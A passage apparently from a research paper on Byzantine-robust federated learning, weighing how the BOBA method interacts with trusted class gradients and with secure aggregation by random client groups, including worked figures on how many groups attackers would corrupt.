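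With c trusted class gradients, the same information would be enough to place every client relative to BOBA's starting subspace, but not for the refit, which needs inner products between clients. On the spam data, BOBA without the refit did little better than using the server's own examples.

Another option is to hide each client's gradient by showing the server only group averages. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) filters these averages, then repeats the process with new random groups. Averages of honest gradients still lie in the honest subspace, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group. If 115 clients with 15 attackers form 23 groups of five, about 12 groups will contain an attacker, leaving too few clean averages for BOBA to fit the honest subspace. Groups of two would leave about three quarters of the averages clean, but each client would have less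 privacy because its gradient would be averaged with only one other.
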